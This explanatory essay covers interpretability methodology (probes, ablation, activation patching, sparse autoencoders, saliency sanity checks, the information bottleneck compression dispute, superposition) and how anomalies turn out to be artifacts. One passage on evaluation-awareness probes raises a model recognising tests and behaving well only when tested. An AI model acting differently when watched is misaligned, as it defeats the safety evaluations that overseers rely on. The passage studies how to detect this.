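# How interpretability research handles unexplained anomalies and findings it cannot replicate

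## Anomalies, artifacts and replications: what the words mean inside a neural network

Interpretability research is the study of how trained neural networks turn their inputs into outputs. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers, called weights, which an automatic training process sets. Engineers can learn very little by reading the weights directly, so researchers run the network, record what it computes on the way to an answer, and try to work out which parts do what. The most ambitious branch is mechanistic interpretability. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of its methods, describes it as reverse-engineering, or breaking a network's computation into components and causes that a person can follow.

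Interpretability research regularly produces unexpected results. An anomaly is a reported pattern inside a network that the theory or method of the time did not predict and that the people who reported it could not explain. Some anomalies lead to knowledge about how networks compute. Others come from the measuring procedure, and it can take years to tell the two apart.

### What there is to measure

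Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. Layers then revise these lists one after another. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has 96 layers. Any number or list of numbers that the network computes while processing an input is called an activation. Activations change with every input, unlike weights, which stay fixed after training.

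The usual picture of how layers communicate comes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Each token has a running list of numbers, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. For one layer:

new stream = old stream + attention output + feed-forward output

The feed-forward part processes each token separately. The attention part consists of several attention heads that run in parallel and move information from some tokens to others. In "Mary lost her keys", a head might copy something about "Mary" to the position of "her". Because layers only add to the stream, the stream at any depth is the sum of the token's original numbers and everything earlier layers added. A researcher can therefore ask how much each part contributed to the answer.

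Elhage and colleagues also point out that rotating the whole stream, together with the weights that read from and write to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. There is therefore no particular reason to expect the 300th number in the list to mean anything. Researchers look instead for directions, which are weighted combinations of the numbers. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, and researchers usually take it to be a direction in the activations. Networks seem to represent more features than there are numbers in their activations by using nearly perpendicular directions, which is called superposition. So even a modest model has hundreds of components and an unlimited number of directions to examine, and some of them will look meaningful by chance.

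### The instruments

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read a property off a network's activations, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. If the probe succeeds on new sentences, the activations contain the information in a form the probe can extract, but the network may not use it. Success can also be easy to achieve, since probes extracted a good deal of information even from randomised networks in studies reviewed in *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021). Failure is weak evidence too. *Excess Separability* (2026), a study of probes for spotting test questions that leaked into training data, notes that a negative result means only that a linear probe could not find the property where the researcher looked.

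Researchers can test whether a network uses a component by ablating it, which means replacing its output with zero or with its average, and observing how the network's behaviour changes. A large change means that the network relied on the component under those conditions. No change is harder to interpret, because another component may do the same job. Setting the output to zero may also give later layers an input they never received in training, in which case part of the damage comes from the intervention itself.

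Activation patching, a gentler method, replaces a component's output with the output the same component gives on another input. Zhang and colleagues illustrate a common version with a model that completes a sentence about the Space Needle with "Seattle". The researcher adds random noise to the numbers for "Space Needle", and the probability of "Seattle" collapses. She then reruns the noisy version many times, each time restoring a single activation from the clean run, at one layer and one token. If "Seattle" comes back, the restored activation carried information that the answer needed. The survey calls such causal tests the gold standard for locating a behaviour, but they require one full run per activation. Variants that need less computation don't support causal claims. *Through the Bottleneck* (2026), for example, skips the restoring step and so claims only a correlation. Even the full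 version shows only where information passes, not necessarily where the network stores it.

A steering vector is a direction that a researcher adds to a model's activations to change its behaviour. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) lists this technique among the field's practical methods. If adding a direction makes the model more polite, the direction is enough to produce politeness, but the model may never use it without the intervention.

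All of these require the researcher to know what to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. It is a second network, trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary, typically with 16 to 128 times as many items as the activation has numbers. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖a‖₁

where x is the original activation, x̂ the rewritten one, a the list of strengths with which the dictionary items take part, and λ the penalty for using much of the dictionary at once. The resulting items are the ones that make rewriting cheap. They often look like features, but the training goal contains nothing about what the network does with them. The rewriting also loses something. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) cites an experiment in which researchers ran GPT-4 on the output of a 16-million-item dictionary, and its predictions became about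 as good as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. The same work treats any description of what a component does as a hypothesis until someone has tested it.

### Anomalies that are artifacts

An anomaly is an observation that researchers cannot explain. For example, an attention head might respond strongly whenever a sentence mentions a river, with no clear reason why a model would need such a head. An artifact is a pattern produced by the measuring method, the data or the analysis rather than by the computation that researchers took it to reveal. The river pattern would be an artifact if every river in the test sentences followed the word "the", as rivers usually do in English, and the head responded just as strongly to "the Alps" and "the Beatles".

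Philosophers of science have found "artifact" surprisingly hard to define. According to a Washington University article, *One researcher's artifact is another's result*, the philosopher Carl Craver and the anthropologist Talia Dan-Cohen say that an artifact arises when something disturbs the causal chain between the object and the measurement, and that what counts as a disturbance depends on what the researcher wants to know. For example, kidney stones make sparkles on a sonogram. An anatomist ignores the sparkles because the kidney contains no such thing, while a physician uses them to find the stones. Similarly, the river head is worthless as evidence about rivers but quite good evidence about the word "the".

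*Data quality, experimental artifacts, and the reactivity of the psychological subject matter* (Feest, 2022) gives a more practical definition. An experimental result is an inference from data and background assumptions, and an artifact arises when one of those assumptions is false. The river researcher, for example, assumed that her two sets of sentences differed only in whether they mentioned rivers. On this account, the way to catch an artifact is to write down such assumptions and test them one at a time.

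Interpretability has its own form of the trap, called the interpretability illusion, in which an explanation passes its usual test without describing the computation the network performs.

### Reproduction, replication and reanalysis

Researchers can follow up on the river head finding in three ways. In a reproduction, a second team reruns the study with the same model, sentences and code, and gets the same scores. A replication tests the claim on new models or data, for example by looking for a river head in a different model. A reanalysis draws a different conclusion from the same network, as the colleague did by trying "the Beatles". A reproduction would not have revealed that the river claim was wrong, because it would have produced the same scores.

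Researchers use these words inconsistently. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) distinguishes reproduction from replication in roughly this way, but notes that some fields use the two terms the opposite way round. Usage also varies among interpretability papers. *Mechanist* (2026), which tests an AI research system on claims from 16 interpretability papers, calls the attempts reproductions, although the system is not allowed to see the original paper or its code. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026), on automated checks of interpretability research, uses "replication" for a rerun of one experiment, in which a score reported as 0.66 came out at 0.72.

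The best numbers on why this distinction matters come from social science. *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), from the Center for Open Science, summarises a programme involving 865 researchers. Of 143 papers tested for reproducibility, 74% gave at least approximately the original result. When independent analysts reanalysed the data from 100 papers using their own methods, 74% of the analyses reached the original conclusion, but only 34% found a similar effect size. Of 164 papers that teams tried to replicate with new data, 49% held up, with effects less than half as large as the originals. Success on one check was only weakly related to success on the others. These rates may not apply to neural networks, but the weak relation is a good reason to ask which check a "confirmed" finding has passed.

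### Four fates

Researchers may later explain a reported anomaly by finding the mechanism behind it, ideally one that predicts where else the pattern should appear. They may instead reclassify it as an artifact, fail to replicate it, or continue to dispute it. A failed replication does not necessarily mean the first report was false, because a pattern may be real in one network and absent from another.

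Some disputes last because nobody has done the decisive experiment. Others concern identifiability, which is whether the available measurements could single out one explanation at all. If two explanations of an attention head predict the same result for every test anyone can run, more data of the same kind will not show which is correct.

These outcomes can also overlap. If the river head turned out to help later layers distinguish places from people, that would explain its response to "the", but the claim about rivers would still be an artifact.

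### The dead salmon

The best-known demonstration of an artifact comes from brain scanning. In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead 18-inch salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what the people were feeling. The scanner divides its field of view into small cubes called voxels, and the researchers tested whether the signal in each of 8,064 voxels differed between photographs and rest. They used a threshold of p below 0.001, meaning that a difference so large would arise less than once in a thousand tests if there were no real difference. Sixteen voxels passed, including a cluster inside the brain cavity.

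With 8,064 tests at that threshold, about eight voxels should pass by chance. The standard processing also blurs neighbouring voxels together, so the voxels that pass by chance tend to form clumps that look like brain regions. When the researchers corrected for the number of tests, no voxel passed, even at much looser thresholds. The correction methods were well known and came with all the major software packages. Yet in the 2010 journal version, Bennett and colleagues found that only 193 of 260 relevant papers from 2008 in the journal *NeuroImage* had used one, as had only 9 of 42 researchers at a conference poster session.

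The same arithmetic applies to a network. Suppose a researcher tests every component of a model for a response to rivers, and the model has 12 layers with 50 components in each, which makes 600 tests. If no component responds to rivers, the researcher should still expect 600 × 0.05 = 30 false positives at p < 0.05. If the tests are independent, the count will usually fall between about 20 and 40. Components that read the same residual stream are hardly independent, so the average stays at 30 but the count varies more, and some studies will find almost no hits while others find many.

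A multiple-comparison correction makes the significance threshold stricter as the number of tests grows. The simplest, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 600 tests, a threshold of 0.05 becomes about 0.00008, which keeps the chance of even one false hit at or below 5%. However, a component with a real but modest effect, such as one with p = 0.001, no longer passes. Methods that control the false discovery rate are more lenient. They allow some false hits but limit their expected share of all reported hits to a chosen level, such as 5%.

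Statistical correction guards only against chance results. Hewitt and Liang's *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) shows a different kind of error. They trained a probe to identify parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an earlier language model, and it chose correctly among 45 categories 97.3% of the time, far too often to be luck. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random category and trained the same kind of probe on these labels, which it could learn only by memorising words. It scored 92.8%. A simpler, linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task but only 71.2% on the random one. The first probe's accuracy was repeatable, but the claim was about ELMo, and much of that accuracy may have come from the probe's own capacity to memorise.

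Null controls help guard against this kind of error. In a null control, researchers run the same analysis where the claimed mechanism cannot exist, for example on a network with random weights. Researchers ran such a test on heat maps for image classifiers in 2018, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls for such controls across the field.

These errors matter more when a safety decision depends on the result. When developers release an AI model, they publish a system card, which reports on the model's abilities and safety tests. One question for such tests is whether the model shows evaluation awareness, an internal or stated recognition that someone is testing it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes probes that separate test prompts from ordinary conversations in six models. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the trained probes reached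 0.7 or more, while randomly chosen directions stayed near 0.5. This control shows that an arbitrary direction isn't enough to separate the prompts, but not whether the trained direction tracks recognition of a test or only the writing style of test questions. For a comparable problem, *Excess Separability* requires two further controls: a probe trained on random labels and the strongest classifier one can build from surface differences alone.

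If such a probe responds to style instead, a developer may wrongly conclude that a model recognises its tests, throw out sound results and retrain the model to remove an ability it never had. The opposite mistake is probably worse. A probe may find nothing because it was applied to the wrong layer, and a developer who takes that result as proof that the model cannot tell a test from real use may trust good behaviour that occurs only during tests.

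## 2017 to 2021: Heat maps, probes and the compression phase

The risk of mistaking a surface pattern for something a network has learned arose with image classifiers, before language-model probes. These classifiers are networks that take in a picture's pixels and return a score for each class, such as "junco", a small American bird. A heat map, also called a saliency map, colours each pixel according to how much it mattered for one of those scores. By 2018 researchers had proposed many ways to draw these maps and often judged them by eye, so a map that highlighted the bird seemed right.

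### Heat maps

The simplest map is the gradient. If x is the picture and S(x) the score, then

E(x) = ∂S/∂x

gives, for every pixel, the rate at which the score would change if that pixel changed slightly. Gradient maps tend to look noisy, so researchers devised variants. Gradient-times-input multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's own value. Integrated gradients does much the same, but first averages the gradient over a series of pictures that fade in from a blank one. SmoothGrad averages the maps for several copies of the picture with random noise added.

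Guided backpropagation changes how the gradient is calculated as it passes backwards from the score, through each layer, to the pixels. Many layers contain ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. At each of these units, guided backpropagation also discards any negative gradient. GradCAM stops at the last convolutional layer, the last one that keeps track of where things are in the picture, so its heat map is coarse. Guided GradCAM multiplies that map by the guided backpropagation map to restore fine detail.

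In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested these methods with two null controls. For the weight-randomisation test, they used Inception v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They replaced its learned weights with random numbers in 17 steps, from the output end down to the pixels. After each step, they redrew the map for the same photograph of a junco and measured its similarity to the original map. A network with random weights cannot recognise a junco, so a map of what the network had learned about juncos should change a great deal.

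For the label-randomisation test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training pictures, so that a handwritten 0 might be labelled 7, and trained a fresh network until it got more than 95% of the shuffled labels right. The network could only do this by memorising them, and it did no better than chance on new pictures. They then compared its maps with those of a normally trained network. They illustrate the reasoning with CT scans: if someone assigned the diagnoses at random and the explanation stayed the same, it never explained how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

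Gradient and GradCAM maps changed under both tests. Guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM maps did not change as the weights were randomized, in any of the networks or datasets. Even when a network had been trained on shuffled labels, guided backpropagation marked most of a digit as evidence for the answer.

With integrated gradients and gradient-times-input, the bird's outline remained visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers, and the maps stayed similar by any measure that ignored whether a pixel counted for or against the class. When the measure included the sign, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. The outline remained visible because both methods multiply gradients by the input. A black background pixel has the value 0, so its product is 0 whatever the network computes, and a white digit on black will show up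 in the map even if the gradients are pure noise.

The guided methods needed a different explanation, and an edge detector supplied part of it. This is an old image-processing routine that marks sharp changes in brightness. It involves no network and no training, yet its output looked strikingly like the maps that had failed. To see why, Adebayo and colleagues worked through a tiny network that slides one 3×3 filter over the picture, applies a ReLU and adds up the results. Its gradient at pixel (i, j) is

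Σ a(i+k, j+m) · w(k, m), with k and m each running over −1, 0 and 1

where the w's are the nine filter weights and each a is 1 if the filter's output at that spot is positive and 0 if not. In a plain patch of sky the a's are all alike, so every pixel gets the same gradient. Where the sky meets a branch, some of the a's switch and the gradient changes, which draws the branch's outline. This happens with a random filter too. Adebayo and colleagues suggest only tentatively that the same principle holds in deep networks.

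This evidence suggests that the guided maps were artifacts, at least as a guide to what a classifier had learned, although they did depend on the picture and the network's architecture. Visual inspection could not reveal the problem, because an outline of the bird is also what people hope to see from a classifier that relies on the bird.

Later work supported part of this result and complicated the rest. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every method that leaves the gradient calculation unmodified responds to randomised weights, which fits the view that guided backpropagation fails because of the step it adds. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) criticised the tests themselves, arguing that their results depend on the pictures used. Its experiments used composite pictures containing, for example, a digit and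 a shape. One network learned to name the digit, another learned to name the shape, and a third had random weights. Both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the label, and both produced maps visibly different from those of the random network, so these tests gave no reason to prefer one method to the other.

The criticism is a good one, because in an ordinary photograph most of the edges often belong to the object of interest. A faithful map may then look like an outline, and a high similarity score doesn't show which one the method produced. But the criticism doesn't justify trusting the guided maps on ImageNet, where a user with only the map could not have told a trained network from a random one.

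The randomisation tests have since become routine. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, describes both and still lists guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM as failures, despite their strong scores on other quality measures. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies weight randomisation to a new kind of classifier, finds that the maps change, and takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model really uses. That conclusion goes too far, because a method that turned the weights into meaningless speckle would also pass, as new weights would give new speckle. Passing shows that a map depends on the weights, but not that the map is correct. Researchers later trained sparse autoencoders on randomised networks for similar reasons.

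### The compression phase

During the same years, a much larger claim about how networks learn was challenged over how it was measured. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, reported that layers train in two phases, first gaining information about the right answer and then spending most of the training time losing information about the input.

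Information here means mutual information, which measures in bits how much one quantity reveals about another:

I(X;T) = H(X) − H(X|T)

The entropy H(X) is the uncertainty about X, calculated as −Σ p log₂ p over its possible values. H(X|T) is the uncertainty that remains once T is known. If X is one of eight equally likely playing cards, its entropy is 3 bits. If T gives only the colour, and four of the cards are red, 2 bits of uncertainty remain, and the mutual information I(X;T) is the difference, 1 bit. For a neural network, X is the input, T the activations of one layer and Y the correct label. A layer that kept everything relevant to the label and dropped the rest would have a high I(T;Y) and a low I(X;T). The information bottleneck, a theory that Tishby and others proposed in 1999, describes the best trade-off between a high I(T;Y) and a low I(X;T).

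In their small experiment, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained 50 copies of a network from different random starting weights. The inputs were all 4,096 possible strings of 12 zeros and ones, each with a yes-or-no label. The network had up to seven layers, the widest with 12 neurons, and each neuron applied tanh, an S-shaped function that maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. For the first few hundred epochs, or passes through the training data, the layers gained information about the label. Over the thousands of epochs that followed, their information about the input, I(X;T), fell, and the 50 networks took very similar paths.

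Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby called the second phase surprising because nothing in the training procedure rewarded it. They argued that it came from stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, which adjusts the weights after each small random batch of examples. After about 350 epochs, the adjustments varied so much from batch to batch that they were mostly noise, and this noise, in their account, removed irrelevant detail from the layers. They believed this loss of detail was largely why deep networks succeed on new data. They also wrote that someone should verify the pattern on larger problems. For handwritten digits, they had checked only that the adjustments became noisy, and had inferred the compression from that.

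#### One neuron, thirty bins

The difficulty comes from the meaning of "information". A trained network of this kind adds no noise of its own, so two different inputs nearly always give at least slightly different activations, and the exact activations identify the input. Alomrani (2021) explains in *A Critical Review of Information Bottleneck Theory and its Applications to Deep Learning* why I(X;T) therefore generally cannot fall during training. With continuous inputs and common activation functions, it is infinite. With a finite list of equally likely inputs, it almost always stays at its maximum throughout training, which here is log₂ 4,096 = 12 bits.

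To get a curve that changes, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby divided the range from −1 to 1 into 30 equal bins and treated outputs in the same bin as identical. The network itself still computes with the full values.

*On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (Saxe, Bansal and colleagues, 2018) showed what this does in a single neuron. Suppose the input x follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the neuron computes tanh(w·x) with one weight w. Since x determines the output's bin, the mutual information between them is the entropy of the bins, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of inputs that land in each bin. The ReLU neuron in the last column computes max(0, w·x), with bins of the same width and enough of them to cover its outputs.

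| Weight w | tanh outputs in the two end bins | Measured information, tanh | Measured information, ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 2.6 bits | 1.1 bits |
| 1 | 9% | 4.9 bits | 3.3 bits |
| 10 | 87% | 2.0 bits | 5.1 bits |
| 100 | 99% | 1.2 bits | 6.8 bits |

When the weight w is tiny, all the tanh outputs fall into a few bins around zero. As w grows they spread out, until at w = 1 they fill the 30 bins almost evenly. After that they pile up in the bins at both ends. When w is 10, for example, inputs of 0.5 and 2 both give outputs very close to 1, so they share a bin. In the limit, the bin indicates only whether x was positive or negative, which is 1 bit. The ReLU neuron's output has no upper limit. Half of its inputs give zero, and the outputs for the rest spread over more and more bins as w grows.

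Networks usually start with small weights that grow in training, so a tanh network tends to show a rise followed by a fall. In the neuron above, this happens with no random batches and no irrelevant detail to remove.

#### Three claims, tested

Saxe and colleagues first reproduced the two phases using the original code. Then they replaced tanh with ReLU, which is more common in practice, and divided the outputs into 100 bins between the lowest and highest values seen during training. Information about the input rose throughout, and no ReLU layer showed a compression phase.

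They next examined whether compression explains good performance on new data. They could calculate the information exactly in linear networks, after assuming a fixed amount of added noise, and these networks performed well without compressing. Tanh networks trained on 30% of the data compressed strongly but still overfitted, doing better on their training examples than on new ones.

The remaining claim was that training on random batches causes the compression. Saxe and colleagues trained networks on the whole dataset at every step, which removes the randomness, and the tanh networks compressed about as much as they had with random batches. The weight updates also went from orderly to noisy in networks that never compressed.

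Another experiment partly supported the original intuition. When 70 of 100 inputs were irrelevant to the task, the network lost information about those 70 while it was learning from the other 30, and its total information about the input increased. A network can therefore discard irrelevant information without a separate compression phase.

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby replied while the paper was still under review on OpenReview, a site that publishes reviews and discussion. *Information Bottleneck* (Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen, 2021) quotes their reply: "The authors don't know how to estimate mutual information correctly". They also gave an example of a ReLU network that showed both phases. Saxe and colleagues then tried two other standard estimators and again found no compression. In 2019 a third group, Noshad and colleagues, applied their own estimator to the ReLU example and found both phases.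 The dispute was now less about one network's behaviour than about which estimator to trust. The 2019 journal version of the critique also shifted towards the question of estimation, and its abstract attributes the three claims to assumptions made to get a finite value for mutual information.

#### Better bins, then no bins

Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019), in *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, found a weakness in the ReLU test. Saxe and colleagues had used one range of bins throughout training, but the largest activation could differ a hundredfold between layers and epochs. All the activations in a layer with small values might then fall into the lowest bin, which would hide any change in them. Chelombiev and colleagues set new bin borders for each layer at each epoch, so that every bin held the same number of distinct values.

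With these bins, some ReLU networks compressed, others only gained information, and in others the information in the hidden layers hardly changed, although the networks differed only in their random starting weights. Averaged over 50 networks, the changes mostly cancelled out. Some other activation functions without an upper limit produced compression even on average, and so did L2 regularisation, a common penalty on large weights. Only compression in the output layer was associated with higher accuracy. Chelombiev and colleagues therefore refuted the idea that compression requires a function that flattens out at both ends, but found little support for the idea that compression explains learning. They acknowledged that they had not derived their estimators rigorously.

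Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen calculated the information exactly over all 4,096 inputs instead of estimating it. They trained networks whose activations could take only 256 values, so the rounding was part of the network's own computation. Every network showed the first phase, and every output layer compressed. In the tanh network only the last hidden layer compressed, and in the ReLU network no hidden layer did. A network for handwritten digits with a two-neuron layer compressed slightly even with ReLU, but the narrow layer limited its accuracy to about 90%. Wider networks exceeded 95%, but they lost almost no information, so the measurement was useless for them.

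Lorenzen and colleagues also reran the older analyses with different numbers of bins. With 30 bins, the ReLU results violated the data processing inequality, under which a layer cannot hold more information about the label than the layer that feeds it. Some of the published curves could therefore contain impossible values. But binning alone did not cause the compression in tanh networks, since compression also appeared in one hidden layer without binning. They had hoped to settle the controversy but conceded that they had not, because the answer depended on the network.

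#### What the falling curve measured

Geiger (2020) reviewed the published studies in *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* and concluded that the compression in information plane plots is often geometric, meaning that the activations for different inputs move closer together and more of them share a bin. *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) give the same explanation. On this account, the falling curve reflected a real change in the network but was wrongly interpreted as a loss of information.

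The distinction matters for the theory because once a layer has lost a detail, no later layer can recover it. If two activations have only moved close together, a later layer with large enough weights can still separate them.

Nothnagel and Geiger (2026) ran the most careful recent test, in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*. They trained 375 networks whose neurons output only 0 or 1, and measured only layers narrow enough for the available data. A layer of ten such neurons has 1,024 possible states, which 10,000 test pictures can cover. In a much wider layer, almost every picture produces a different state, so the information estimate stays at the logarithm of the number of pictures, whatever the network does. Most of the networks ended training with at least 25% less information about the input than at their peak. In one network for handwritten digits, the measured layer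 had nearly collapsed into ten patterns, one for each digit.

Compression went with better results in some cases and worse results in others. The correlation between retained information and accuracy ranged from −0.76 to +0.86, depending on the task and the network. One likely reason is that a layer can lose information either by dropping irrelevant detail or by failing to learn the task. The cases Nothnagel and Geiger plotted also lacked the early rise in information about the input that marks the first phase in tanh networks. That information was highest in the first epoch.

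They also call the 2021 measurements unreliable, because eight neurons with 256 levels each have about 10¹⁹ possible states and a sound estimate would take some 10³⁵ samples. The objection is fair for the results on handwritten digits, because the digits are a sample from a much larger population. It seems weaker for the synthetic task, where the 4,096 strings are the whole population, so nothing has to be estimated.

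Results for larger networks are still mixed. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) cites a 2023 analysis that found both phases in VGG16, an image classifier. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) reports that for ResNets, which are also image classifiers, binning gave interpretable results but a second estimator did not.

Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, studied the question in language models by following the OLMo2 family through training. The models with 7 billion and 32 billion weights first gained information and then slowly compressed it. The model with 1 billion weights gained information but then drifted instead of compressing. Across 47 finished models, those that retained less input information for each bit about the output tended to do better on benchmarks, with a correlation of 0.52.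 They used another estimator, which compares the direction of each activation with a set of random reference directions and so works like a softer kind of binning. They claim only that its values are useful for comparing models, not that they equal the true entropy. The correlation also does not show that compression causes good performance, the claim that Saxe and colleagues disputed.

The compression phase is reproducible in small tanh networks, but it has failed to replicate as a general law of training, and little evidence supports it as an explanation of why networks perform well on new data. A falling curve in a new model will remain hard to interpret as long as its shape depends on the estimator.

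### Probes on random networks

Language researchers faced a related problem with probes, whose high accuracy did not necessarily show that a network had learned grammar. In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (2018), Kelly Zhang and Samuel Bowman reported that probes for grammatical properties did strikingly well even on a language network with random, untrained weights.

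A probe can succeed on a random network because the network still turns each word into numbers, which are similar each time the word appears. With enough examples, the probe can learn that the numbers for "dog" go with "noun", much as it could learn from a dictionary. Zhang and Bowman's results fit this explanation, because the random network's advantage disappeared when they gave the probes less training data. Work on images gave similar results. Adebayo and colleagues cite several studies in which randomly initialised networks proved useful for classification or for cleaning up noisy pictures.

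A random network is a good null control for the claim that training put grammar into a network. Hewitt and Liang's control task, which assigns words to random categories, tests the probe instead. Their measure, selectivity, is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. On ELMo, a linear probe and a more powerful one were nearly tied on accuracy, but the linear probe had a selectivity of 26 points and the more powerful one only 4.5.

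Measuring selectivity can also change a conclusion about the network. Probes on ELMo's first layer identified parts of speech slightly more accurately than probes on its second layer, which suggests that the first layer represents them better. But the second-layer probes were much more selective, so some of the first layer's higher accuracy may have come from the probe memorising word identities. Hewitt and Liang also found that dropout, a common way to restrain a probe by switching off random parts of it during training, did little to improve selectivity, while other restraints worked.

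Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) defended powerful probes in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. They argued that a researcher who wants to know how much information the activations contain should use the most accurate probe available, because a weaker one will underestimate it. They also pointed out an awkward consequence of the data processing inequality. A network computes its activations from the sentence, so the activations cannot contain more information about the sentence's grammar than the sentence itself does.

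Both sides have a point, because one is measuring whether the information is present and the other is measuring how easily a simple later step could extract it. The information is nearly always present, even in random networks, so finding it is not very interesting. For measuring ease of extraction, the probe's power matters and a control task is informative. Most reports of high probe accuracy from before 2019 lack such a control, which makes it hard to know how much of the accuracy is due to the network.

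### One BERT neuron, several concepts

Other researchers looked at single neurons without using a probe. The usual procedure is to run many sentences through the model, sort them by how strongly one neuron responds, read the top ten or so, and name what they have in common. This involves no classifier that could memorise the answer.

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* how naming a neuron's concept from the sentences that activate it most can fail. They tested this method on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, using sentences from four collections, including Wikipedia and a set of books. A neuron's top sentences within one collection often shared an obvious theme, but its top sentences in another collection often shared a different and equally obvious one. Two researchers who each used only one of these collections would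 often have confidently named different concepts for the same neuron.

A single neuron can seem to detect different things in different datasets. Suppose a neuron's response to a sentence is proportional to how much the sentence concerns sport plus how much it concerns the past. In a collection of match reports, every sentence is about sport, so the neuron will respond most to sentences about old matches and look like a detector for the past. In a history book, every sentence is about the past, so it will respond most to sentences about ancient games and look like a detector for sport.

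Bolukbasi and colleagues traced the illusion partly to this narrowness, since any ordinary collection covers only a small fraction of possible English sentences. The geometry of BERT's activations also contributes, because sentences with similar meanings tend to have similar activations. The sentences at the far end of almost any direction will therefore resemble one another. The illusion affected weighted combinations of neurons as well as single ones, so researchers cannot avoid it by searching for directions instead.

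This was an interpretability illusion because the usual test, a clear theme among the top sentences, gave a positive result, and anyone who repeated it on the same collection would have found the same theme. Running the same model on a few more collections exposed the error. Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos had called for falsifiable hypotheses in interpretability the year before, and a neuron's label becomes one when it is used to predict the top sentences in a collection its author has not yet seen. Bolukbasi and colleagues still allowed that some directions may track one concept across all kinds of text, while others do so only within a particular collection or among closely related sentences.

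## 2020 to 2026: Neurons with unrelated triggers and attention heads that oppose the answer

The BERT neurons seemed to detect different things in different collections of text. A year earlier, in *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) had described a neuron that responded to unrelated things within a single collection of pictures. The neuron, labelled 4e:55 in the image classifier InceptionV1, responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

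To check whether cats and cars share some subtle visual property, the researchers used feature visualisation, in which a program adjusts the pixels of an image until a neuron responds as strongly as possible. The resulting images contained a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no sign of a common element.

Polysemantic neurons are a serious obstacle to reading a network's weights. If two connected neurons each have five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections. Olah and colleagues suspected that such neurons result from superposition, in which the network spreads each feature over many neurons, presumably to save space.

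### Three features in two dimensions

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) worked out when superposition is useful. The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, but using them causes some interference, meaning that when one feature is active, others look slightly active too.

Their toy network receives a list of feature strengths, x. Each strength is usually zero and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses x into a shorter list, h, and then tries to recover it:

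h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction for one feature, and b is a list of adjustable offsets. Training reduces the squared difference between x and x′, with more weight on more important features.

Suppose three equally important features must share two numbers. The network could give two of them perpendicular directions and drop the third. Or it could keep all three, as arrows of length 1 at 120 degrees to one another:

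W₁ = (1, 0), W₂ = (−½, √3/2), W₃ = (−½, −√3/2)

The interference between two features is the dot product of their arrows, which here is cos 120° = −½. If only feature 1 is active, at full strength, then h = (1, 0). With b at zero, the three readings are 1, −½ and −½. The ReLU replaces the negative numbers with zero, so the network recovers (1, 0, 0) exactly.

Those errors would remain in a network without the ReLU. In the formula Elhage and colleagues use for that case, each feature's interference with each other feature adds the square of their dot product, or ¼, to the loss. The six such terms add up to 1.5, while storing the third feature reduces the loss by only 1. A purely linear network therefore has a lower loss without superposition.

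The ReLU helps less when two features are active at once. With features 1 and 2 both at full strength, h = (½, √3/2) and the readings are ½, ½ and −1, so the model recovers both features at half strength. If all three are active at full strength, the arrows cancel and the model recovers none of them.

Whether sharing helps therefore depends on how rare the features are. If each feature is fully on with probability p, independently of the others, and otherwise off, the average squared error of the three-arrow arrangement is 1.5p² + 1.5p³. A network that drops the third feature and always guesses its average value has an error of p(1 − p). The two errors are equal at p = ⅓. Compared with dropping the feature, sharing more than doubles the error when each feature is on half the time, but makes it about 65 times smaller when each is on once in a hundred inputs.

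The same example produces a miniature polysemantic neuron. Features 2 and 3 each lower the first number in h by ½ when active, although the two features are unrelated.

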